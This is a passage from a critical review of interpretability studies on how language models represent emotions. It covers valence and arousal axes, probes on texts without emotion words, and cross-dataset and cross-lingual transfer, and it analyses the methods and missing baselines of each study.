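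The last four rows are not quite comparable with the first two. They use a different set of human ratings, and each figure is the highest from 31 or 40 layers, which biases it somewhat upward. The choice of layer matters a great deal. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation for valence on the model's own stories peaks at 0.83 at layer 16 of 42 and drops to 0.14 one layer later. The original study looked two thirds of the way up, which in Gemma is layer 28. The correlation there is 0.10, so a study using only that layer might have concluded that the model does not represent valence. In Apertus, by contrast, the correlation is close to zero in the first half of the layers and rises sharply after that.

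The model may still represent valence at layer 28 despite the low correlation there, because the test only measures whether valence is the *largest* source of variation among the emotion vectors. Valence could be a smaller source of variation and still be readable. The overall arrangement of the vectors in Gemma-4-E4B stays fairly similar across all its layers, which fits this explanation. In both models, though, the direction that best matches valence changes from layer to layer, so a probe fitted at one layer can't be expected to work at another.

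### Fitting the two axes directly

We can search for valence and arousal directly instead of relying on them to be the first two components. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, did this in Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. Instead of machine-written stories, they used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that human annotators labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". For each emotion, they calculated the mean activation at the last token of its comments and subtracted the corresponding mean for the neutral comments.

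They then asked each model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal on a scale from −1 to 1, and used ridge regression (a regression with a penalty on large weights) to find the combination of principal components that best reproduced the ratings:

valence axis = β_1 p_1 + β_2 p_2 + … + β_k p_k

Here p_1 to p_k are the main components of the emotion vectors and the β's are the fitted weights. In Llama, positions along the fitted axes correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. No single component correlated with arousal at more than 0.54, which agrees with the finding in Claude that arousal is spread over several components. But the regression fitted several weights to only 27 emotions, so the high correlations are partly a product of the method.

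A better test uses words that were not used in the fitting. Sun and colleagues ran 44,728 English words through Llama, one at a time, and compared their positions on the two axes with human ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, a difference they attribute to the lack of context around isolated words. Together with Hollowell's result for token vectors, this suggests that a model can get much of valence from vocabulary, while arousal depends on the situation.

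Sun and colleagues also report that the emotions form a circle on the two axes, as in the human circumplex. They measure circularity by dividing the average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances, which gives 4.08 for Llama, 3.13 for the smaller Qwen model and 2.76 for the larger one. Points scattered evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.8. A ring is therefore plausible in Llama, but the larger Qwen model's score is no higher than evenly scattered points would give.

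These findings are useful whether or not the emotions form a circle. Steering the models along the two axes shifted the tone of their output in the expected direction, so the axes affect what the models write as well as describing the data.

### The objection from affective neuroscience

Sofroniew and colleagues describe Claude as having "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of an emotional person and driven by representations of emotion concepts. Goldenberg and Gross, psychologists who study emotion, do not dispute that a machine could have emotions, but they object in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) that this description is wrong about how emotions function.

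Goldenberg and Gross argue that a single consistent vector for fear is a poor sign that a model has anything like human fear, because human emotions vary. People appraise the same event differently, and the brain activity that goes with an emotion varies too. They cite a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies by Lindquist and colleagues, which found that categories such as fear and anger did not go with consistent or specific activity in distinct brain regions. Later work found that the patterns of activity are widely distributed, and differ between people and between instances of the same emotion in one person. Goldenberg and Gross think the model's vector looks more like a learned representation of what the word "fear" means.

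The argument is persuasive against treating a vector as an emotional state, but weaker against the claim that Claude represents emotion *concepts*, because that is close to what Goldenberg and Gross propose instead. A concept can be stable even if its instances vary. For example, people can agree on what fear is even if they don't all feel it in the same way.

It is also unclear how consistent the vectors are. The extraction method averages over 1,200 stories and returns one vector per emotion, so it would return one even if the stories had little in common. Suppose that half the fear stories move the activation by (2, 0) and the other half by (0, 2), perhaps because half are about physical danger and half about embarrassment. The average is (1, 1), which matches none of them. Checking for this would require measuring how individual stories vary around the average. The researchers did find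 fitting passages in other documents, but these are only partial evidence of consistency because they were the passages with the strongest responses, which don't show how many fearful passages the vector misses.

The comparison with the brain is also loose. Some of the variation in the human studies is between people, which has no counterpart in a single model. Variation between models might be a closer match. Different models have similar valence axes, but these appear at very different depths.

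Goldenberg and Gross's second point is that emotions reorganise how a person processes everything else. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these effects last longer than a reflex. They think Claude's emotion vectors only shift its output, as any other feature of the context would, because each pass through the network has the same fixed structure. The sequence of layers is fixed, but attention in a transformer depends on the activations, so an emotion vector could in principle change which parts of a text the model draws on. This could be measured, but Goldenberg and Gross do not offer a measurement. They say that evidence of sustained changes in attention, processing speed and the kind and likelihood of responses would change their minds.

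Sofroniew and colleagues found little evidence that emotion vectors represent a lasting emotional state. The vectors track whichever emotion is most relevant to the text at hand, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. They also looked for a lasting state with a linear probe trained on dialogues, including some in which a character hid an emotion or talked about something unrelated. On held-out dialogues of the same kinds, the probe picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that scored highest had little discernible emotional content, so the probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting state might still exist in a form that a linear probe can't find, or the model might retrieve the emotion from earlier text each time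 it is needed.

### Encoding an emotion and feeling one

Sofroniew and colleagues say explicitly that their results do not address whether Claude feels anything. The "afraid" vector comes from stories about frightened characters, so when it activates on a message from someone who hears a burglar at the door, the simplest explanation is that the message is about fear. The same vectors represent the emotions of fictional characters, the user and the assistant, although the model also has separate directions for the emotions of whoever is not speaking.

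Reading a person's state from a model doesn't require knowing whether the model has experiences of its own. A vector can indicate that a message is from a frightened person in either case.

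## Do emotion probes respond to meaning or to emotion words?

A sadness probe that gives a high score to "I was devastated by the loss" may be detecting the writer's sadness or only the word "devastated", and more tests on similar text can't show which. A probe that responds only to emotion words could miss any distress in a message from a woman who asks about her prescription after losing her job, because she doesn't name a feeling. Steering with a direction that comes from emotion words may also only make a model more likely to use those words.

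Keeman (2026) overstates the case in *Whether, Not Which* by arguing that every earlier study of emotion inside language models had this problem. He objects to crowd-enVENT, the collection of event descriptions, but *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes an example from it that describes fear without naming the emotion: "A housemate came at me with a knife". In a follow-up, *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), Keeman also objects to the stories about emotions that Claude wrote for Sofroniew and colleagues, although the instructions for those stories banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. Still, when only some texts in a dataset name the emotion, a good overall score doesn't show which texts the probe can handle.

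### Vignettes without emotion words

Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short vignettes that convey an emotion only through the situation and what people do. They cover rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance, with three topics for each emotion and four vignettes for each topic. In one grief vignette, a woman sits at a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee, a man's photo and a small urn. He also used 96 neutral texts on the same topics, and 80 texts from crowd-enVENT that contain emotion words.

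The neutral texts are meant to differ from the emotional ones only in what is at stake. In one pair from the larger set that Keeman released a month later, a father finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, he looks at the same kind of account statement and sees that the balance has grown by four percent.

Keeman ran the texts through three open-weight models, Llama 1B, Llama 8B and Gemma 9B, each with and without the training that turns a model into an assistant. He fitted linear probes at every layer, using the activation at the colon just before the model names the emotion. Probes trained to tell emotional texts from neutral ones reached an AUROC of 1.000 in all six models (one table gives 0.999 for one model). They reached that score between 9% and 38% of the way through the layers.

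To check whether the probe was separating vivid writing from flat writing, Keeman wrote 24 detailed passages on topics such as watchmaking and cave formations and scored them with the probe from the smaller Llama assistant. The probe gave them an average 4% probability of being emotional and classified none as emotional, so vividness alone doesn't explain its results. But the passages also contain no danger, urgency or relationships between people, so the probe could be detecting that something important is happening to someone, which is broader than emotion.

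### Which emotion is it?

Identifying the specific emotion was harder. The table shows AUROC for probes that distinguish the eight emotions. The last column tests the keyword explanation most directly, because those probes were trained on texts with emotion words and tested on texts without them.

| Model | Texts with emotion words | Vignettes, probe trained on vignettes | Vignettes, probe trained on texts with emotion words |
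|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, assistant | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 |
| Llama 1B, base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 |
| Llama 8B, assistant | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 |
| Llama 8B, base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 |
| Gemma 9B, assistant | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 |
| Gemma 9B, base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 |

Keeman describes the difference between the first two columns as a drop of 1 to 7%, with larger models losing less. A small drop in AUROC can correspond to a much larger drop in accuracy. If each emotion's score followed a bell curve and the scores were independent, a probe with an AUROC of 0.989 would pick the right emotion out of eight about 94% of the time, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.933 would do so about 74% of the time.

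The vignettes contain no emotion words, so a probe that detected only those words would score at chance (0.5) in the last column. The actual probes kept between 71% and 91% of the above-chance performance of probes trained on the vignettes. So they had learned much more than emotion words, even when those words were an easy cue in their training data. The drop in performance could come from reliance on emotion words or from other differences between the two sets, such as length and style.

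Probes did better in the opposite direction, when trained on vignettes and tested on texts with emotion words (0.924 to 0.961). Keeman takes this as a sign that the vignettes give a purer emotion signal. A simpler explanation is that texts with emotion words are easier for any probe.

### Topics and telltale words

A probe could also classify the emotion from the topic. If most vignettes about bereavement were grief vignettes, for example, detecting bereavement would be enough to predict grief. The vignettes for each emotion therefore cover three topics. Those for grief are about a death, a ruined career and the end of a relationship.

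Keeman used a permutation test to check whether the activations group by emotion across topics. The test measures how much more similar the activations for grief vignettes from different topics are to one another than to those for other emotions. It then shuffles the emotion labels many times and counts how often the shuffled labels produce a difference at least as large as the real one. If that almost never happens, the real difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

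None of the 48 tests (eight emotions in each of six models) was significant after correction for the number of tests. Grief came closest, with uncorrected p-values of 0.006 in one model and 0.004 in another, but chance alone would produce a value below 0.01 about once in every two sets of 48 tests. The topic question remains open because the samples were small. Keeman estimates that they gave only a 20 to 40% chance of detecting gaps of the size he typically saw.

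The probe results don't settle the question either. Keeman used ordinary cross-validation, training each probe on a random four fifths of the texts and testing it on the rest. The training texts would usually have included vignettes with the same topic and emotion as a given test vignette. A probe could therefore score well by learning that stories about stolen savings go with rage, without learning anything that applies to rage in general. Training on two topics and testing on the third would have been a better check.

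Individual words can also hint at an emotion without naming it, so a text with "grief" and "devastated" removed may still contain "urn". Keeman ran a standard word-list sentiment tool on the larger set of 192 vignettes and their neutral versions, and it distinguished the two groups far better than chance. None of the strongly positive or negative words it detected were names of emotions, but they included "death", "died" and "wrong". Keeman argues that this is situational vocabulary rather than leakage. That's a fair defence if the question is only about emotion words, but a probe that adds up words like "died" doesn't need to interpret the situation either.

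Emotion words can make a large difference to how well a classifier identifies emotions. An off-the-shelf classifier trained on labelled Reddit comments named the right emotion for 82.5% of texts with emotion words but only 5.2% of the vignettes. Random guessing among its seven categories would give about 14%. The classifier did worse than that partly because it labelled most kinds of vignette as disgust, and its seven categories can't match all eight emotions. It still gave the vignettes a higher probability of being emotional (0.44) than the neutral texts (0.24).

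The missing control is a classifier trained only on how often each word appears in the vignettes. If it also separated emotional from neutral texts almost perfectly, the AUROC of 1.000 would be little evidence that the models interpret situations. Such a result wouldn't be very surprising, given how much valence structure Hollowell found in Gemma's token vectors alone.

### Does the patch carry the emotion?

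Keeman also tried activation patching, copying the activation from a text with emotion words into a run on a vignette, at the position where the model gives its answer. When the two texts had the same emotion, the patch succeeded in 7 of 8 pairs in each of the three models he reports in detail. When they had different emotions, such as rage and grief, it succeeded in all 17 pairs.

Keeman concludes that the patch carries a general signal that the text is emotionally important, and that the model then identifies the specific emotion from the vignette. This would explain why a rage activation helps the model with a grief vignette, and would fit the probe results, where detecting emotion was easier than classifying it.

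He defines success in two incompatible ways. His description of the method counts a patch as successful if it moves the model's answer towards the emotion of the text it was copied from. On that definition, patching rage into a grief vignette succeeded because the model's answer moved towards rage, so the patch did carry the specific emotion. His conclusion that detecting an emotion and naming it are separate processes follows only if success means that the model correctly answered "grief". Many of the best results also came from late layers, where the activation at the answer position may already contain most of the answer. Until someone checks which definition the code used, this experiment isn't good evidence for his conclusion.

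Another experiment gives clearer support for a difference between texts with and without emotion words. Keeman switched off one layer's attention or MLP output at a time and measured how often the model still named the right emotion. In the smaller Llama assistant, only 1 of 16 attention layers was critical (accuracy fell by more than 20% without it) for texts with emotion words, but 12 were critical for the vignettes. In the Gemma assistant, no single layer was critical for either. A small model seems able to get the answer from an emotion word with little processing, but to need much more of its network when there isn't one. However, switching off a layer also disrupts everything else the layer does, and that alone might reduce accuracy more on longer or more complicated texts.

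### How far to trust the vignette study

All of this comes from one preprint by a single author who also wrote the vignettes. No independent readers checked which emotion each vignette conveys, so the labels record what Keeman intended. If he tends to write about rage and grief in different styles, a probe could learn those styles rather than the emotions.

Every prompt also began with two worked examples that contained emotion words and were labelled "joy" and "sadness". These examples could have primed the model to detect emotion. Keeman found that attention at the answer position went largely to the prompt's structure and these two labels, whichever set the text came from. When he reran one of the six models, the smaller Llama assistant, without the examples, the scores hardly changed (for naming the emotion, 0.938 without them and 0.934 with them), which suggests the examples had little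 effect on that model's results.

The perfect scores for detecting emotion are less impressive because the task may have been too easy. The vignettes show emotions at their peak, while the neutral texts describe situations with almost nothing at stake. Because all six models scored perfectly, the test also can't show whether larger models are better. Keeman suggests that even a 1B model could detect distress in a message to a crisis chatbot from someone who avoids emotion words. But such messages are usually in the first person, and many are much less dramatic than his vignettes. His larger set includes 48 vignettes of moderate intensity, but he hasn't published probe results for them.

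### Keeping the words and changing the meaning

We can test whether probes respond to meaning rather than emotion words by changing what a text means while keeping its wording nearly the same. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using emotion vectors they had built from stories. In one test, a user says how much Tylenol they took for back pain, and only the number of milligrams changes. The vectors' activations shifted as the dose rose from safe to dangerous.

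In a variant of this prompt, the user feels "really great", has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, and asks for help getting more. The vector for "terrified" is more active at the higher dose, whereas a probe that added up emotion words would give both versions the same positive score. This is strong evidence against the keyword explanation for this vector, but it also shows that the vector doesn't measure how the user feels, since the user at the higher dose feels great despite being in danger. The vector would therefore be misleading as a measure of the user's fear, but useful for detecting whether the user needs help.

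The researchers also compared statements that a user is feeling an emotion with statements that they are not feeling it. Here the emotion word is present both times, so a keyword detector would respond to both. In another test, a user who has been married for ten years writes that things have been really "hard" or really "good" lately. The message then continues with identical sentences about an anniversary party. The results depend on the layer:

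| What changes | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Dose of 1,000 or 8,000 mg | No clear difference at the number | "Terrified" is more active at 8,000 mg, especially just before the reply |
| Feeling or not feeling an emotion | Similar response at the emotion word | The response falls to near zero for "not feeling" |
| Things have been "hard" or "good" | Large difference at that word, little over the shared sentences | The difference continues into the shared sentences and is pronounced just before the reply |

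Early layers mostly encode the emotional tone of the current words. Later layers combine those words with their context and represent the emotion relevant to what the model will write next. But by the end of the user's statement, the early layers already distinguish "feeling" from "not feeling". *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar pattern using sparse features, which are components that a second network separates out of a model's activations. The features that influenced which emotion the models named appeared mainly in the middle and late layers.

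So probes can respond mainly to emotion words at one layer and to meaning at another layer of the same model. A probe on an early layer might wrongly indicate fear in "I'm not scared any more". A probe on a late layer handles the negation better, but when read just before the reply, it may reflect the reply's tone as well as the user's state.

The early-layer results also give a reason to doubt Keeman's view that reaching perfect detection so early is a strength. If early layers mostly encode the tone of individual words, we'd expect early detection from a probe that relies on "died" and "urn". In the smaller Llama assistant, emotional and neutral vignettes were perfectly separable by layer 4, but the average score for his vivid neutral passages did not fall below 0.17 until layer 7 and reached 0.04 at layer 10. The later layers evidently removed some false signals that the perfect score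 at layer 4 had hidden. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and read the activations at different places.

The test with "hard" and "good" is weaker evidence of interpretation than the other two. It shows that the model carries the emotional context forward, but a model could do that by copying the tone of "hard" into later positions.

Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote twelve prompts that each suggest an emotion without naming it, such as an eviction notice after 18 months of unemployment for "desperate". The matching vector usually responded most. But the prompts aren't entirely free of emotional language. The one for "loving" contains "grateful", the one for "guilty" contains "I feel terrible", and the one for "angry" ends with wanting to scream. The "loving" vector was also active for all twelve prompts, including the one about a break-in, probably because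 the model was preparing a kind reply. With only one prompt per emotion, we can't estimate how often the vectors would miss an emotion in a real message.

### Emotion or just positive and negative?

A vector could respond to meaning without representing a specific emotion. The "afraid" vector, for instance, might mostly indicate that something is bad. In the workshop paper *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) examined how emotion vectors relate to positive and negative sentiment in two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They built vectors for eight emotions from 7,417 labelled Reddit comments, both with and without the step that removes directions common in neutral text.

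That step mattered much more than it had in Claude. It raised the vectors' AUROC for recognising emotions in new comments, averaged over all layers, from about 0.61 to about 0.89. At the layers the researchers later used, one direction accounted for over 99% of the variation in neutral text, so the raw vectors may have consisted mostly of something unrelated to emotion.

The researchers then scored each text on the eight raw vectors and trained a classifier to predict sentiment from those scores alone. On tweets, it was right 88.7% of the time in the smaller model and 90.7% in the larger, close to the 91.7% and 93.5% that a classifier got from the full activation. On sentences from film reviews, it was right 81.9% and 79.1% of the time, compared with 89.1% and 91.3% from the full activation. The eight emotion vectors therefore contain most of what a linear classifier needs to judge sentiment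 in tweets, but less of what it needs in reviews. Between 41% and 67% of the sentiment direction (measured by squared length) also lay in the space that the emotion vectors span, compared with about 1% or less for random directions.

To see whether the models use this information, Khan and colleagues removed the entire space spanned by the emotion vectors from the activations. Accuracy on tweets fell by more than 9 percentage points in both models, while removing a random space of the same dimension lowered it by less than 1 point. Activations have much larger components along the emotion vectors than along random directions, so removing the emotion space changes them more. To make the comparison fair, the researchers scaled down that removal until both changes were the same size.

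| Texts | Extra accuracy lost, 0.5B model | Extra accuracy lost, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 2.39 points | 1.10 points |
| Film-review sentences | 0.66 points | 0.57 points |

These are the losses beyond those from the random space, using the raw vectors. Only the losses on tweets remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and in the larger model a stricter method left that result uncertain. The researchers conclude that their findings do not establish "a uniquely emotional mechanism". The emotion vectors may affect sentiment judgements only because they overlap with the sentiment direction, which had the larger effect in every steering test.

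The models may still use emotion information despite the small losses. Based on the average sizes the paper gives, matching the random removal would mean taking out only about 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger, leaving most of it in place. The models are also tiny by current standards, and judging whether a tweet is positive doesn't require telling fear from anger.

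Khan and colleagues didn't control for emotion words, so their study can't show whether the vectors respond to words or meaning. But it does limit what we can conclude from success on sentiment. If a probe only separates good news from bad, general valence is enough to explain the result, and we need tests between emotions of similar valence to show anything more specific.

### How much of the shortcut survives?

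In the later layers of large models, emotion probes respond to more than emotion words. Negation stops an emotion vector from activating, and a dangerous dose activates the "terrified" vector even when the message is cheerful. Probes still use emotion words when they are present and lose some accuracy without them. The loss is largest in small models and when the probe has to identify the specific emotion. Early-layer probes are the most likely to mistake an emotion word for an emotional state.

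The hardest possibility to rule out is that probes rely on other telltale words, such as "died" or "eviction". Keeman's vignettes can't rule it out, because each situation has its own vocabulary. Tests that keep the wording fixed can, but so far they consist of a few prompts in one proprietary model. A better test would use many pairs of realistic messages that share almost all their words but describe different states, and report how often the probe gets both messages in a pair right.

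## Do emotion representations carry over to other datasets and languages?

The emotion vectors described so far come almost entirely from English text, usually of a single kind, such as Reddit comments or stories written by a language model. Vectors that respond to meaning in that text could still fail on a German play or an Italian YouTube comment, where people express feelings differently and other annotators chose the labels. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) tested this broadly in five small open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2, each with and without assistant training, and Ministral.

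### An emotional subspace from rewritten sentences

The researchers started from a corpus they had built for an earlier paper, *Reading with Intent* (2025). They had taken about 371,000 passages from English Wikipedia and had language models rewrite them in eleven tones, including anger, fear, envy and sarcasm. A passage about a bridge, for example, would have an angry version and a fearful version. The facts stay roughly the same, so the averages for the different versions should differ mainly in emotion. As with Claude's stories, the labels show which tone the model was told to use, not an emotion that someone felt.

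They ran the sentences through each model and averaged the activations over the tokens to get one vector per sentence. They then subtracted the overall mean and applied singular value decomposition, which on centred data finds the same directions as principal component analysis. The first 50 directions form what they call the emotional subspace, and projecting an activation onto it reduces the activation to 50 numbers.

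The decomposition works as intended only if emotion is the largest systematic difference between the sentences. For Claude's emotion vectors, averaging had already cancelled most of the variation in topic. Here the decomposition uses individual sentences, which still differ in topic, so some of the 50 directions may encode topic or style.

Reichman and colleagues interpret the first four directions as valence, sense of control, approach versus avoidance, and arousal, based on how the emotions rank along each one. They say the match with psychological theory is inexact. The second direction, for example, has fear and sadness at one end and happiness and surprise at the other, which is roughly how valence would also arrange them.

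### Measuring whether two spaces match

The human-written texts come from eight datasets in six languages (English, Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French), although the abstract of *Emotions Where Art Thou* gives the number as five, perhaps leaving out English. The researchers compared each dataset with the rewritten English sentences in several ways.

The simplest measure is centroid cosine similarity. A centroid is the average activation for one emotion. For each emotion the datasets share, such as fear, the researchers computed one centroid from the German plays and one from the rewritten sentences, then measured how closely the two point in the same direction.

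A high cosine similarity is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a model's activations often share a large component. Suppose the centroid for fear is (10, 1) and the one for joy is (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, even though they lie in opposite directions from their average, (10, 0). The baseline needed here is the similarity between mismatched pairs, such as German fear and English joy, which the paper does not report. Keeman did report mismatched pairs when he compared his vignettes with texts that contain emotion words. In the smaller Llama assistant, the average similarity was 0.940 for the same emotion and 0.938 for different emotions. In the larger one, the averages were 0.887 and 0.780, so similarity did depend on the emotion. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), which compares emotion vectors between models, reports how strongly each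 model's activations point in the same direction, to caution readers about raw cosines.

The researchers also tested whether a linear map can turn one space into the other:

W* = argmin ‖YW − X‖²

Each row of Y is the activation for a human-written sentence, and the same row of X is the activation for a rewritten sentence with the same emotion label. W is a matrix of weights that predicts each row of X from the matching row of Y, and W* is the W with the smallest total squared error.

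A good fit, like matching distances, does not guarantee that a probe will transfer. For example, fear and joy might lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the German plays but at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in the rewritten sentences. A W that swaps the entries would then map one space onto the other without error, even though the two fear centroids have a cosine similarity of 0. The paper also gives no baseline for its errors, which average between 0.89 and 1.90 for the five models, such as the error for pairs with different emotions or for sentences left out of the fit.

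Stress and distortion compare distances instead of directions. To calculate stress, we subtract the distances between items in one space from the matching distances in the other, square the differences and divide their sum by the sum of the squared distances in the first space. If three distances are 2, 3 and 4 in the first space and 2, 3 and 5 in the second, the stress is 1/29, or about 0.03. A stress of zero means the distances match exactly. Average distortion is the average factor by which distances stretch, here (1 + 1 + 1.25)/3, or about 1.08. This average can be 1 even when half the distances shrink by 50% and the other half grow by 50%, so the paper also measures how uneven the stretching is.

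For comparison, the researchers computed the same measures for school maths problems, which should have little emotional structure. In the Llama assistant, stress was 0.28 for the maths problems, 0.36 for English headlines and 0.29 for German plays, so by this measure the headlines and plays matched the emotional subspace no better than the maths problems did. Average distortion separated the maths problems more clearly. It was 29 for them and between 0.52 and 1.04 for five of the nine test sets. For the other four, the researchers reported only the share of layers with high distortion, which ranged from 40% to 71%.

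### Similar averages, modest accuracy

The researchers also trained linear probes on activations projected into the emotional subspace and tested them on the human-written texts. The table shows the results beside the centroid similarities.

| Model | Centroid similarity, English | Centroid similarity, other languages | Probe accuracy, English | Probe accuracy, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
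| Llama, base | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Llama, assistant | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| OLMo 2, base | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| OLMo 2, assistant | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Ministral | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The averages nearly coincide, yet the probes get more than half of the individual texts wrong. This is possible because a centroid doesn't measure the spread of texts around it. Suppose that on some direction, in both English and German, sad texts average −1 and happy texts average +1, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. The centroids then match exactly across the two languages. But the best threshold, 0, is only a third of a standard deviation from each average, so it classifies only about 63% of texts correctly in either language.

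More texts would not improve this. The average of 900 sad texts has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so we could locate the centroid precisely and still misclassify 37% of single texts. More directions could help. If nine independent directions each separated the emotions this weakly, a probe using all of them would be right about 84% of the time, and the centroids would match just as well as before. Centroid similarity is therefore almost useless for predicting a probe's accuracy.

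An accuracy of 0.39 to 0.47 needs to be compared with what guessing would achieve. Reichman and colleagues describe their probes as above chance, but give neither the number of classes nor the chance level for any dataset. Their steering experiment uses nine labels (eight emotions and neutral), so guessing evenly would be right 11% of the time. The original label sets differ. GoEmotions has 28 labels, so even guessing would score under 4%. The Hindi dataset has five classes (Kumar, Chugh and colleagues, 2019, *BHAAV*), so even guessing would score 20%.

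Uniform random guessing is also a weak baseline when some classes are much larger than others. *Cross Domain Emotion Recognition using Few Shot Knowledge Transfer* (2021) reports 5,512 GoEmotions comments labelled with admiration and 96 with grief. If half the sentences in the Hindi stories were neutral, a classifier that always answered "neutral" would score 50%, about as well as the probes do. We don't have the class frequencies for the Hindi stories, so we can't rule this out.

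The results for single datasets show another problem:

| Dataset | Texts | Accuracy, Llama base | Accuracy, other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | English Reddit comments | 0.52 | 0.40–0.49 |
| CARER | English tweets | 0.35 | 0.49–0.65 |
| SemEval-2007 | English headlines | 0.46 | 0.49–0.61 |
| EmoEvent | English tweets | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| EmoEvent | Spanish tweets | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Bhaav | Hindi short stories | 0.36 | 0.45–0.55 |
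| Emotions in Drama | German plays, 18th and 19th centuries | 0.29 | 0.43–0.45 |
| MultiEmotions-It | Italian YouTube and Facebook comments | 0.46 | 0.56–0.66 |
| EmoTextToKids | French texts for children | 0.39 | 0.57–0.62 |

Four models score 0.11 on EmoEvent in both languages, the score expected from guessing among nine labels. The same models do far better on other tweets, and the Llama base model gets about half of EmoEvent right. A fault in the evaluation, such as mixed-up labels, seems more likely than a real failure in both languages. Without EmoEvent, those four models average between 0.51 and 0.56, so the overall averages probably make the probes look worse than they are.

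Noisy labels also limit how well any probe can score. *Emo Pillars* (2025) notes fairly low agreement among GoEmotions annotators, and its models reached an F1 of about 0.55 after training on GoEmotions. The classifier in the original *GoEmotions* (2020) paper had an F1 of 0.86 for gratitude, 0.47 for anger and 0 for grief. F1 and accuracy aren't directly comparable, but a probe that is right 40 to 50% of the time on these comments may do nearly as well as a classifier trained on them.

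### Is the subspace universal?

Reichman and colleagues say in their abstract that the results indicate a "universal emotional subspace", but in the body of the paper they limit this claim to languages and styles that are reasonably well represented in the training data, and to the directions of emotions rather than exact distances. Llama 3.1 officially supports all six languages, so the study doesn't test the languages where transfer is most likely to fail. The OLMo assistant also had high distortion in about half of its layers.

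On this evidence, text that annotators label as sad has a similar average activation in several languages and genres, and a probe can recover some of the labels there. Because baselines are missing, it is hard to tell how much of the similarity reflects emotion.

Language is also hard to separate from genre, since the German texts are all plays and the Hindi ones all stories. EmoEvent is the exception, with tweets in both English and Spanish. The Llama base model, the only one with usable scores on EmoEvent, got 55% right in English and 50% in Spanish. This suggests that changing the language lowers accuracy only slightly when the genre stays the same, though the result comes from one model and one pair of closely related languages.

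A more direct test is to take an emotion direction from one dataset and use it on another. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, report that they could exchange directions between datasets with little effect on performance. This is stronger evidence than matching centroids because a direction has to work on single texts. They also report that the common representation appears in the later layers, which fits the difference between early and late layers in Claude.

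Reichman and colleagues also tried to change which emotion a model perceives in a text. For each target emotion, they trained a small network to shift activations within the subspace. Llama then named the target emotion for 83% of English texts, up from 9%, and for 84% of texts in the other languages, up from 8%. Results in Hindi were weaker, averaging 67% in Llama and 46% in Ministral. Because the training rewarded the model for producing the target emotion's name, these results show that the method can change the model's answer in several languages, but not that the model reinterprets the text. In one French example, steering towards fear turned "I knew that I was taking risks" into "I fear that I was taking risks", which adds an emotion word but describes the same situation.

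### Moving from one language to another

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, found good transfer for a different kind of vector. They gave a model prompts with five labelled examples of emotion recognition and averaged the output of each of 20 attention heads (the parallel units in a layer's attention component) at the last token. They summed these averages to get a function vector, which they added to the residual stream when the model labelled a new text without examples. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over emotions, for Qwen3-8B.

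| Language of the text | No vector | Vector from the same language | Vector from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4 | 53.7 | – |
| German | 16.9 | 41.9 | 44.1 |
| Chinese | 18.4 | 43.5 | 44.2 |
| Spanish | 41.4 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| Russian | 52.5 | 74.5 | 72.1 |

An English vector works about as well as one from the language of the text. It helps even when the prompt mixes the emotion labels with irrelevant ones such as colours and nations. But the vector encodes the *task* of labelling emotions. The model receives the same vector whether the text is angry or joyful, so the information about which emotion the text expresses must come from the text's own activations. Part of the improvement may also come from a change in answer format, because in this setting the researchers counted only the first token of each answer, so a correct answer that began with "The" would have scored zero.

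Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, transferred an emotional direction itself, with much poorer results across languages. They wrote one short story for each of nine emotion classes, had a language model paraphrase each story 50 times, and took the first principal component of the nine class averages as a valence axis. In English, the axis from Qwen3-4B worked well, separating positive from negative film reviews with an AUROC of 0.83 without training on sentiment labels. The axes agreed much less between languages, with cosine similarities of 0.47 for English and Spanish, 0.46 for Spanish and French, and only 0.16 for English and French. Qwen3-4B's performance fell to chance on translated stories, but a multilingual text encoder's did not.

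Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.47 still indicates some shared structure. The method is also fragile because it takes whichever component is largest among nine points. Valence may be the second-largest component in French, and the same ambiguity exists in Gemma-4-E4B.

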